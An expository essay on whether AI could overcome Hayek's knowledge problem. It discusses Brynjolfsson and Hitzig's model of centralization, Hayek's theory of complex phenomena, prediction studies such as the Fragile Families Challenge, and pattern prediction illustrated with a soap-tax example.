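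Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's second proposition brings in Hayek by assuming that a café earns nothing without its manager's local knowledge, and that she cannot pass this knowledge to anyone. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with only one manager the other café is useless, because the person who knows how to run it is absent. The multiplier *λ* therefore drops out. The manager in the example gets £2 for her extra effort if headquarters owns the café and £5 if she owns it, however large the gains from coordination would otherwise be. Headquarters' incentives are the same in both cases, so local ownership is always better.

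If an AI system can record and copy the manager's knowledge, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café. The model then works as it did at first, and central ownership is better whenever *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. Local ownership no longer has to be better once knowledge is transferable, and the outcome depends on how much there is to gain from coordination.

Headquarters must also be able to use the information it receives. A third proposition covers a chain of *N* similar cafés whose headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. Central ownership is then better if

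*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only ten cafés needs a multiplier above 12. A multiplier of about 2.4 is enough if it can follow 50, and about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*. They note that the language models of 2025 could take in up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up facts in much larger collections.

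### Early evidence from retailing

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from older information technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking all its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that generated each store's orders automatically. Headquarters staff, not store managers, decided what each store would stock.

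Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that large firms have gained market share. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40% now. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and other colleagues found earlier that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in number of employees.

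These figures fit the model but are weak evidence about AI, because industries can become more concentrated for many other reasons, including mergers, and the retail trend began long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that past trends need not continue as AI becomes more powerful. Their one example of an AI system running a business is a test in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The shop made no profit, and some of the AI's choices were comically bad.

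The retail cases also differ from central planning. Walmart's headquarters took over decisions from its store managers, but the company still bought its goods at market prices and could lose customers to other shops.

### Could AI strengthen local managers instead?

The economist Avi Goldfarb objects, in a comment published with the chapter (*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*), that a great deal of tacit knowledge is held at headquarters. A café chain's head office knows how to run a marketing campaign and manage suppliers, while much of what the local manager does is written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes head-office knowledge easy to copy, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. He expects the technology to spread quickly, since 40% of American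 adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

Part of this objection can be expressed in the model as a rise in *α*. If AI lets a café owner forecast demand and plan her stock without headquarters, her local autonomy might rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The coordination multiplier needed to guarantee that central ownership wins then rises from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards as well as inwards, but think central control will still be more attractive where the gains from coordination are large. The model cannot settle the disagreement because nobody has measured *λ* or *α* for real firms that use AI.

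Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several other reasons decisions might stay local. People still do better than models in some rare cases, such as unusual medical diagnoses. Even if AI systems made every decision, a local system could sometimes react before a distant one received the news. A rover on Mars, for example, has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a human pilot or doctor to decide, and people may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also think local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence or rapid innovation. They expect these exceptions to cover a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

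### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The model largely leaves out competition. Its managers can gain some new knowledge about their neighbourhoods, but each already has her local knowledge at the start, and the earnings from any given amount of effort are fixed. There is no rival chain and no newcomer with a strange idea. Goldfarb doubts that such a model can support broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he leaves that for others to judge.

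Several of Hayek's defenders argue that this omission matters most. The economist Daron Acemoglu had asked whether Hayek would have accepted central planning if planners had much more computing power. Kiesling replies that some knowledge exists only when people face a choice. Few people could say in advance what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, but they find out when they see one on sale for $1.99 at an airport with a free water fountain nearby. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a working note from 2026, concludes that even a superhuman AI could not plan an economy if the information it needed arose only through the market it was replacing.

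The sparkling water example is a better argument against questionnaires than against AI. A model trained on millions of purchases may predict quite well what a thirsty traveller will pay, even if the traveller could not. Consumers in a planned economy could still choose among goods at posted prices, as they do in Lange's scheme, so a planner would still see their choices. The argument against AI is stronger for new products and production methods, because there are no past choices to learn from.

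Other replies rely on obstacles that technology can reduce. DBx (2026), on Cafe Hayek, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek. According to the company, planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and a centralized AI would face the same difficulty. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. But AI, unlike an abacus, can be trained on recordings of skilled work, and sensors and models can at least partly deal with knowledge that is tacit, local or fleeting. Private knowledge is harder to collect, because people may have good reasons not to share it. *Context Engineering*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, instead argues that an AI system may be able to process anything, but somebody still has to decide what it needs to know.

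An essay from the Cosmos Institute argues that planners would also change the economy they were trying to measure. People act on their expectations, which they revise when they learn that somebody is observing them or intervening. The essay concludes that "there is no fixed economy waiting to be measured." A planner's model would therefore go out of date, though the planner might anticipate some of the reactions, as a shop does before it changes its prices.

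One reader of the essay replied that it gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever plan a whole economy, but none to doubt that economies will become far more centralized. The reader argued that neither an ant colony nor a human body has a central planner for most of what goes on in it, yet the body is much more centralized, and AI could make the economy more like a body. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

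Such a change could affect discovery even if nobody set up a planning board. A chain of a thousand cafés can test a new menu in ten of them and compare the results more carefully than any single owner could. But an idea that headquarters rejects won't be tried unless somebody outside the chain can still open a café.

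## Organized complexity: why averages and correlations may not be enough

An economist who wants to predict next month's prices has only one economy to study, whereas a café chain can compare many similar shops. She also cannot get all the facts about that economy, and Hayek thought that averages would not make up for the missing facts because of the way the parts of an economy are connected. Averages do work for insurance companies, which cannot tell which of their customers will die this year but know quite accurately how many will.

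### How many parts does a pattern need?

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), Hayek proposed measuring the complexity of a kind of pattern by the smallest number of elements an instance needs to show all the characteristic attributes of its class. By this measure, a heap of a million bricks is no more complex than a heap of twenty, because twenty bricks are enough to make a heap.

A planetary orbit needs two elements, a star and a planet, while a thermostat needs about five: a thermometer, a setting, a switch, a heater and a room that loses heat. Together these keep the room near 20 degrees when the weather changes, but not if any one is missing.

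A market needs more elements, but it is hard to say how many. Hayek said in his Nobel lecture that competition produces certain results only among "a fairly large number of acting persons." Yet two buyers and one seller are enough for the buyers to bid against each other. If an economist also requires that no single trader can noticeably change the price, she may need hundreds of people. If she also wants a shortage of tin to spread to its substitutes, she needs several goods. Hayek thought his criterion was unambiguous, but it gives a number only once someone decides which attributes are characteristic.

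The count also depends on what an observer treats as one element. The historian of economics Stefano Fiori argues in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge* (2009) that the level of analysis determines which variables are relevant. For example, an engineer counts five parts in a thermostat, but a physicist could count trillions of atoms.

Hayek also expressed the measure as the number of distinct variables that a model needs to reproduce the pattern. The two versions give different results for a gas. A gas has a steady pressure only if it contains a very large number of molecules, but physicists can relate its pressure to its volume, temperature and quantity in one short equation. To call a gas simple, Hayek needs the version that counts variables.

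Fiori's main criticism is that Hayek combined the number of variables with the connections between them and let the number dominate. Even elementary structures can have many variables, and the parts of simple systems are connected too. A system with few variables can still be hard to predict. Moldoveanu, introducing a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena*, points to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 published a three-variable model in which two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results.

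### Weaver's two kinds of complexity

Hayek took his other idea, that connections matter, partly from the American mathematician Warren Weaver. In *Science and Complexity* (1948), Weaver distinguished two kinds of problem with many variables, which he called disorganized and organized complexity. Hayek called the first kind "unorganized".

Weaver explained disorganized complexity, the kind found in a gas, with a billiard table. Physicists can calculate the path of one ball and, with much more effort, those of two or three, but ten or fifteen are too much work. If millions of balls roll at random on a huge table, nobody can follow a particular ball, but physicists can easily calculate how many balls hit a stretch of the rail each second and how far a ball travels on average between collisions.

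The calculation depends on the balls moving at random. Weaver imagined lining them up along one side of the table and starting them all straight across it. The balls would never hit each other or two of the four rails. Even with the same number of balls and the same average speed, the averages physicists had worked out for the random table would be wrong.

The same thing can happen to an insurer. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying in a given year. If the deaths are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the number will be between 80 and 120. Now suppose the customers live in 100 villages of 100 people, and the only cause of death is a flood that strikes each village one year in a hundred and kills everyone there. Each customer's risk is still 1% and the average is still 100 deaths a year. But in more than a third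 of years nobody dies, and in about a quarter at least 200 people die.

In problems of organized complexity, many factors are, in Weaver's words, "interrelated into an organic whole." One of his examples was a chemical that is poisonous although its mirror image, made of the same atoms, is harmless. Others were the price of wheat and the way genes shape an organism.

Weaver wanted science to learn to deal with such problems within fifty years, and put his hopes in electronic computers and in teams drawn from several sciences. Such teams had already helped the British and American armed forces during the war with questions such as how large a convoy should be and whether it should zigzag.

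### Two networks with the same averages

Connections can matter even when the averages are the same. In an invented example, two towns each have six firms and six trading links, and every firm has exactly two partners. In one town, the firms form a ring, and each trades with its two neighbours. In the other, they form two separate groups of three, and each firm trades with the other two in its group.

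Suppose a firm closes a week after any of its partners closes. If one firm in the ring fails, its two neighbours close the next week, their neighbours close the week after, and the last firm closes in the third week. In the other town, the failed firm's two partners close after a week and the remaining three firms survive.

The ring can also be the less fragile arrangement. Suppose instead that a firm closes only when it has lost both partners. If two firms that trade with each other fail at once, the ring loses only those two, because their other neighbours each still have one partner. In the town with two groups, the third member of their group loses both partners and closes too. To predict the damage, an economist needs to know who trades with whom and what makes a firm close.

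A statistician who had a list of the links could tell the towns apart, for example by counting the sets of three firms that all trade with one another. One town has two such sets and the other has none. But she would have to collect data on which firms trade with each other, because a survey of how many partners each firm has would not be enough.

### Hayek's case against statistics

Hayek argued, in a passage Fiori quotes, that statistics makes large numbers manageable by treating the individual elements "as if they were not systematically connected." This does no harm when the elements are unconnected or when their connections do not affect the result. But in an organized structure, statistics leaves out part of what determines the outcome. Hayek concluded in 1974 that predicting specific events in such a structure requires full information about each element, and that without it we can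 make only pattern predictions, which the next section explains.

Hayek's main example was unemployment. He admitted that Keynes's followers had strong quantitative evidence for a link between total spending and employment, but he thought the real cause of much unemployment was a mismatch between what people wanted to buy and where workers were employed. Suppose an economy has 50 workers in building and 50 in textiles, and enough spending to employ all 100. If the spending supports 50 jobs in each industry, everyone can work. If it supports 70 in building and 30 in textiles, 20 textile workers have no job until they can move to building, although total spending is the same.

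The example shows that totals can hide a mismatch, but not that mismatch caused the unemployment of the 1970s. Hayek conceded that he had no figures for how far actual wages and prices were from those that would have removed the mismatch. Statisticians can partly reveal such a mismatch by counting vacancies and unemployed workers separately for each trade.

Hayek's 1964 essay makes a more sweeping argument. He asked readers to imagine that computers were natural objects, and that scientists had found a large number of them and wanted to predict their behaviour. He thought the scientists would never succeed unless they knew the theory that determined the computers' structure, and that no amount of statistics on the correlation between inputs and outputs would bring them any closer. Moldoveanu takes this to mean that scientists would need access to the code, which would also lead them to think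 about the machines in terms of algorithms instead of electrons.

This argument is partly right, as a box with two switches and a lamp illustrates. The lamp lights when exactly one switch is on. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, the lamp is lit half the time whether a given switch is on or off, so neither switch alone correlates with the lamp. Yet someone who records what the lamp does in all four combinations can predict it perfectly without opening the box.

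If a lamp lights when an odd number of 40 switches are on, a complete record of the switch combinations and their results would have about 1.1 trillion entries. An observer who tried one combination a second would need some 35,000 years to compile it. Anyone who knows the rule can predict at once whether a given combination will light the lamp.

Hayek was therefore right that correlations can miss how a machine works, and that knowing its structure can make an impossible amount of observation unnecessary. But he was wrong to rule out learning from inputs and outputs altogether. Machine-learning programs fit a rule to examples and can often use it to predict new cases. How well this works depends on the machine being imitated. A program could learn to imitate a simple calculator from examples, but engineers design good encryption so that nobody without the key can predict its output from earlier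 inputs and outputs.

Hayek allowed an exception for cases where scientists have information about many whole structures of the same kind, such as the animals of one species, and can treat each structure as a single element. Statistics can then help them find out which properties tend to occur together. He added that they need an independent way of recognizing which structures belong to the kind, and that even then they could not learn from statistics how each one is built.

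### Does protein-structure prediction refute Hayek?

Hayek thought probably nobody would seriously claim that statistics could elucidate even the structure of organic molecules, which he considered not very complex. Proteins are organic molecules, and computer programs that learn from data now predict the shapes of many of them very accurately.

Proteins are a clear case of organized complexity. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape affects what the protein does. Two chains with the same numbers of each amino acid can fold differently if the order is different.

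In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a regular blind test of protein structure prediction. Entrants received the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

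DeepMind trained the program on protein structures that laboratories had measured. For each new protein, the program also looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one position has to fit the other.

Hayek's remark about molecules is wrong if "elucidate" means finding out the structure. AlphaFold 2 had many whole structures of the same kind to learn from, so it falls under his exception, but it achieved more than he thought the exception allowed. He expected comparisons between structures to reveal nothing about how each one is built, but correlations between positions turned out to be good evidence of this. If "elucidate" means explaining how the structure forms, his remark is more defensible, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without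 describing how the chain folds.

AlphaFold 2 does not contradict Hayek's argument about averages, because it uses the identity and position of every amino acid in the chain. This is the full information about each element that Hayek said a specific prediction requires.

Economists cannot easily use this method to predict a whole economy, because there are only about 200 national economies and each changes as people invent products and governments pass laws. The forces that fold a protein do not change, so a structure measured in 1990 is still useful for training. AlphaFold 2 was also considerably less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Within an economy, however, researchers can compare millions of households and people.

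### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, the best-known test of how well machine learning can predict individual lives. The challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and had also visited homes, tested the children and questioned teachers.

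The organizers gave participants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. Six outcomes were measured at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Participants saw these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

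The organizers scored each team by how much it improved on a simple guess, which was to predict the average for every family:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of the squared errors of the simple guess)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. At 0.05, it was 2.5% smaller.

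Salganik and colleagues found that the winning entries, for all their complicated methods, predicted only slightly better than a model that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

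These results do not straightforwardly confirm Hayek's argument. The families were whole structures of the same kind, so they fell under his exception, yet statistics still predicted little about them. Salganik and colleagues suggest that social scientists may understand family life correctly but lack a theory of why its outcomes are hard to predict. Hayek's theory is one candidate, but there are more ordinary explanations. The data covered only a few thousand families and left out genetic and geographic information. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) adds that the outcomes were sparse and noisy. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) and concluded that researchers should expect many such predictions to fail even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

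The organizers had chosen only six outcomes, and others might have been easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. They have so far used half the families and are keeping the other half for a later check. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

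A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But Cantrell and colleagues could predict height almost as well from just the child's sex and height at age nine. Across all outcomes, the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

A larger dataset did not solve the problem either. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 had a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on government records of about four million people. Others used a survey whose training set included outcomes for only 987 people.

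Sivak and colleagues scored the models by *F*1, which combines the share of predicted parents who did have a child (precision) with the share of actual parents whom the model found (recall):

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model based on government records had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an *F*1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an *F*1 of 0.76. Part of this difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for that, the survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the government-records model, which was trained on data from millions of people.

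The survey's advantage came largely from questions about whether people intended to have a child and when. A model that used only these answers scored 0.64, while one based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25. This fits Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, but it also shows that researchers can sometimes collect such knowledge by asking people.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck in conceiving, carrying a pregnancy to term and contraception. Even a model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions could score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below this range, so these kinds of luck explain only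 part of the difficulty. The rest could come from missing facts, poor methods or chance events elsewhere in people's lives, and the contest cannot show how much is due to the connections Hayek emphasized.

Newer kinds of model may do better, but the evidence is mixed. In the Dutch contest, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer (the type of neural network that language models are based on) both scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly less than an older method based on decision trees. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on descriptions of about 65,000 people's lives did better than traditional models across a set of 18 prediction tasks. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that life histories written out as text were also effective for predicting who would move house. But a model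 that does better than others may still be inaccurate, and Cantrell and colleagues have not yet tried the newest methods on their 484 outcomes.

Cantrell and colleagues found that general outcomes were easier to predict than specific ones. They had expected this, because luck has less effect on whether a teenager gets good grades in most subjects than on whether they get an A in mathematics. Outcomes that combined several survey answers, such as a scale of material hardship based on 11 questions, had a median *R*² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. Even the combined outcomes were hard to predict, so making a prediction less specific does not by itself make it reliable.

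## Pattern prediction: what it states and what it leaves open

In Hayek's account, a pattern prediction states that a certain kind of order will appear under specified conditions. It describes how the parts of the order will fit together and leaves open their number, size or identity. Combining several survey answers into one score also makes a prediction less specific, but in a different way.

### Rugs, crystals and comets

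In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), Hayek gives the example of a rug with a pattern of diamonds and meanders (bands that wind back and forth). Someone who knows only this about a rug can't tell how many diamonds it has or what colour they are, but she can pick it out from a pile of striped and flowered rugs. If the rug turns out to have stripes, she knows her information was wrong.

Wade Hands (2018), in *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science*, quotes two further examples that Hayek took from the physical sciences. In the first, a mineralogist states that the crystals of a certain mineral are hexagonal. In a well-formed crystal of emerald, which is one such mineral, neighbouring side faces meet at 120 degrees whether the crystal is a millimetre or ten centimetres long, so the mineralogist can state the angle exactly without knowing the crystal's size.

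Hayek's other example is an astronomer who assumes that a body moving under the gravity of another will follow a conic section (an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola). With more facts, she can make a more specific prediction. A comet as far from the sun as the earth is will follow an ellipse and return if it moves at less than about 42 kilometres a second, or follow a hyperbola and leave for good if it moves faster. If she knows its exact position, speed and direction, she can calculate the whole path. Hayek thought physicists generally assume that they can always make a prediction more specific in this way, at least in principle. He doubted that scientists who study life, the mind or society could always do so.

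Hayek also explained the idea mathematically. In a passage quoted in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, he wrote that every algebraic equation defines a class of patterns, and that replacing the variables with definite values gives an individual pattern. For example, the equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² describes every circle centred on the origin, and setting *r* to 5 gives one of them. A pattern prediction is one a scientist can make without knowing all the values.

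Hayek had already argued in his 1955 essay that specific and unspecific predictions differ only in degree. In the passage that DBx reproduces, he compared forecasting the second at which the moon will be full tomorrow with forecasting that it will not be full then. He counted both as predictions, along with a forecast that one of three things will happen. He added that a forecast of what will not happen may matter more than most others, for example to a traveller who learns that there will be no water on the way.

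### Natural selection as an explanation of the principle

An explanation of the principle shows how a kind of pattern comes about without explaining every detail of a particular instance. Hayek thought the most familiar example in the natural sciences was Darwin's theory of evolution. Organisms have more offspring than can survive, the offspring differ slightly from one another, and they pass on some of these differences. Those better suited to their surroundings leave more descendants. Over a long time, this process produces a great variety of organisms adapted to their surroundings and to one another.

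A biologist who understands the theory of evolution by natural selection could not have deduced from it that there would be giraffes. She would also have needed a record of every relevant mutation, drought and predator over millions of years. Hayek described the theory as "a general pattern whose detail we can never fill in", but still thought it had great value.

The theory of evolution by natural selection does exclude some things. Hayek wrote that biologists would regard it as refuted if horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings, or if people cut off a hind paw in generation after generation of dogs and puppies were then born without that paw. Natural selection alone does not exclude the second case. Darwin believed that parents could pass on some characteristics they had acquired during their lives, and biologists rule out the inheritance of a lost paw because of what they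 have since learned about heredity. How much a pattern prediction excludes therefore depends on how much of the mechanism the scientist knows.

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that Hayek treated explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing. The theory of natural selection is better known for explaining the past, but biologists can also use it to make predictions of the same general kind. If a hospital uses one antibiotic heavily, biologists expect resistant bacteria to spread there, even though they may not know which mutation will cause the resistance.

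### A tax on soap

In the bread example, the economist could predict the direction of a change without any numbers. An invented soap market shows how each number she learns makes her prediction more specific. At a price of *p* pence, buyers want *a* − *bp* bars a week and makers offer *c* + *dp*. Each extra penny reduces the number of bars buyers want by *b* and increases the number makers offer by *d*, where *b* and *d* are both positive.

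The government now makes sellers pay a tax of *t* pence on each bar. If buyers pay *p*, sellers keep only *p* − *t*, and supply equals demand when

*a* − *bp* = *c* + *d*(*p* − *t*)

Solving for the buyers' price gives

*p* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*) + *td*/(*b* + *d*)

Without the tax, the price would be (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*), so the tax raises it by *td*/(*b* + *d*). Since *b* and *d* are both positive, *d*/(*b* + *d*) is between zero and one, so the price rises by less than the tax. People buy *btd*/(*b* + *d*) fewer bars of soap because each bar costs them more.

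The same conclusion follows without algebra. If the price rose by the whole tax, sellers would keep as much per bar as before and make as many bars, but people would buy fewer and soap would pile up. If the price did not rise at all, people would want as many bars as before, but sellers would keep less per bar and make fewer. So the price has to rise by part of the tax. This holds whenever a higher price leads buyers to want less and sellers to offer more, even if demand and supply don't follow straight lines.

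Suppose the tax is 6 pence, and the economist learns from past sales that *b* lies between 1 and 3 and *d* between 1 and 2. The price rises least, by 6 × 1/(3 + 1) = 1.5 pence, when buyers respond strongly and sellers weakly. It rises most, by 6 × 2/(1 + 2) = 4 pence, in the opposite case. Tighter bounds on *b* or *d* would narrow this range further.

| What the economist knows | Rise in the buyers' price |
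|---|---|
| The tax is 6p, and *b* and *d* are positive | More than 0p and less than 6p |
| Also that *b* is between 1 and 3 and *d* between 1 and 2 | 1.5p to 4p |
| Also that *b* is exactly 2 | 2p to 3p |
| Also that *d* is exactly 2 | 3p |
| Also that *a* is 100 and *c* is 20 | 3p, from 20p to 23p |

She needs *a* and *c* to calculate the price itself, but not to calculate how much it rises. If the finance minister only wants to know how buyers and sellers will share the tax, she can answer him without knowing *a* or *c*. Measuring *b* or *d* more exactly also narrows the prediction. Scheall, who built a scale of prediction on Hayek's idea, traces this point to the 1955 essay.

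All of this holds only if many sellers compete. Suppose one company makes all the soap, and its sales fall by 2% whenever it raises the price by 1%. It makes the most profit by charging twice what an extra bar costs it, so a tax of 6 pence a bar raises its price by 12 pence. Competition is one of the conditions of the economist's prediction, and she has to check it like any other fact.

This market is far from complex in Hayek's sense. It has only four unknown numbers, which a statistician could probably estimate from how sales and prices respond to a few changes in taxes and costs. The economist can then go from predicting the pattern to predicting particular outcomes, as the astronomer can with the comet.

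The work grows quickly when goods affect one another. Suppose people can also wash with shower gel, which has no tax but otherwise sells in a market with the same values, 2 for *b* and 2 for *d*. For every penny added to the price of either product, people buy one more unit of the other. If soap rises by *x* pence and gel by *y* pence, supply equals demand in both markets when

4*x* = 12 + *y* and 4*y* = *x*

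The price of soap now rises by 3.2 pence instead of 3, and gel rises by 0.8 pence. To work this out, the economist had to learn how the two products affect each other. With a thousand products, she would need a million numbers to describe how demand for each one responds to every product's price, including its own, and she would still know nothing about production.

### Probabilities, conditions and vague forecasts

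A pattern prediction can give a range without probabilities, although people sometimes describe it as a forecast with a probability attached. The economist who predicts a rise of 1.5 to 4 pence has not said that any part of this range is more likely than another. To give probabilities, she would have to know or assume how likely the various values of *b* and *d* are. If every combination within her limits is equally likely, there is a one in four chance that the price will rise by more than 3 pence, because this happens only when *d* is larger than *b*. A rise of 5 pence would contradict her range, but it would not contradict a forecast that gave only this one in four chance. A rise of 3.5 pence would be compatible with both.

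Pattern predictions are usually conditional. According to Hayek, economic theory describes the kinds of patterns that will appear if certain general conditions hold. But a conditional prediction can also be completely specific. For example, "If the government taxes soap at 6 pence a bar, the price will be 23 pence" predicts an exact price.

The economist's pattern prediction has definite limits, though they may be far apart, whereas nobody can state the limits of a vague prediction. If she says only that soap will become "rather dearer", she and her critics can argue afterwards about whether a rise of half a penny was enough. In the same way, someone who knew how strongly buyers and sellers of coal respond to price could tell which adjustment numbers would let the planning board's price settle, without knowing where it would settle. Moldoveanu makes a similar point about chaotic systems,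 such as Lorenz's three-variable model, in his introduction to *The theory of complex phenomena*. Researchers often cannot predict the exact state of such a system, but they can predict the boundary between orderly and chaotic behaviour and test that prediction precisely. Whether economists' pattern predictions are testable enough is a separate question.

### Why Hayek distrusted averages

Hayek distrusted averages because of what they omit, although pattern predictions leave out detail too. In the example with two products, the price of soap rises by 3.2 pence and that of gel by 0.8 pence, an average of 2 pence. The average would be the same if soap did not rise at all and gel rose by 4 pence. The economist's theory rules that out, because the price of gel rises only in response to the price of soap and always by less. A pattern prediction can describe this relation, which even a very exact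 average omits, while leaving every price open.

Someone who relies on averages may therefore miss what matters. In the earlier example of builders and textile workers, the same total spending could employ all 100 people or only 80, depending on which goods people bought. Hayek called the supposed link between total spending and total employment "fundamentally false" and thought that governments had done harm by acting on it. He suspected that economists preferred totals because statistical offices publish them. He also blamed the failures of economic policy partly on the wish to imitate physics, where researchers can usually measure the factors that are important in their theories.

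A follower of Keynes could reply that "employment will fall if total spending falls sharply" is itself a pattern prediction, since it names a kind of event and leaves open which people will lose their jobs. The statement does have the right form, because nothing in Hayek's definition prevents a total from being part of a pattern, just as the pressure of a gas is part of a simple one. Hayek's main disagreement with the Keynesians was over whether the mix of spending matters so much that the total is a poor guide. That is a factual question, and Hayek admitted that he lacked the figures to settle it.

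### When the formula is the end result

Hayek thought that economists often cannot put numbers into equations like the ones for soap. If they cannot find the values, he wrote, the theory stays algebraic and becomes "the final result of our theoretical efforts" instead of a tool for making particular predictions. His main example was the set of equations Walras wrote for all markets at once.

In one of his 1961 lectures, quoted by Cafe Hayek (2017), Hayek said that the aims of economic theory must remain modest because of what it studies, however mature it becomes. He also warned that economists who claimed to know more would be tempted to create conditions in which they really could predict specific events. A government that fixes the price of soap at 20 pence, for instance, can predict next month's price perfectly, but it can no longer learn from the price whether soap has become scarce.

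However, his claim depends on the field and the date. The equations for soap are an end result only if nobody can estimate *b* and *d*, and that may change when shops start to record every sale. Hayek allowed for this when he wrote that patterns may be all we can know "for the present, or perhaps forever." He gave no general test of whether the limit in a field is temporary or permanent. Economists who accepted too early that it is permanent might stop collecting data that would have made their predictions more specific.

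### Are there laws of the market?

People usually take a scientific law to mean that one thing regularly causes another. In a postscript to the 1964 essay, which *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* quotes at length, Hayek also concluded that this notion was clear enough for problems with two or perhaps three variables, but not for a complex structure.

In the market without gel, a tax of 6 pence raises the price of soap by 3 pence only while *b* and *d* are equal. If soap buyers become more sensitive to the price and *b* rises from 2 to 4, the same tax raises the price by 2 pence. An economist can derive a "law" like this for every pair of values of *b* and *d*, but each fails as soon as the values change. Hayek concluded that only the whole set of equations is generally valid. To name the cause of a price, someone would have to give all the equations and all the values in them.

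John Gray, in Econlib, takes this to mean that Hayek doubted whether exact prediction through laws was the right model for any science of complex phenomena. The soap market suggests a narrower conclusion. "A tax on soap raises the buyers' price by less than the tax" links one cause to one effect and holds for every positive *b* and *d*, so long as sellers compete. It looks much like an ordinary law without a number. Laws with numbers can be useful too if the other values change slowly. A finance minister who found last year that half of a tax on soap fell on buyers has a reasonable estimate for next year, even though it isn't a law of nature.

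### Models that explain no actual case

Some fifty years after Hayek's essay, philosophers of biology reached a similar idea by starting from a different question. In *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, Rohwer and Rice (2013) ask how biologists can learn anything from models that are plainly false. They discuss the Hawk-Dove game, which models animals of one species competing for food or mates. Such animals often hold back instead of fighting to the death, which is puzzling if natural selection favours whatever helps the individual.

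In the usual version of the game, there are two kinds of animal. A hawk always fights, and a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. Suppose the food is worth 4 points and a serious injury costs 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the food or being injured, so each gets −3 on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 2 each. If 40% of the animals are hawks, then

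- a hawk gets 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 on average;
- a dove gets 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average.

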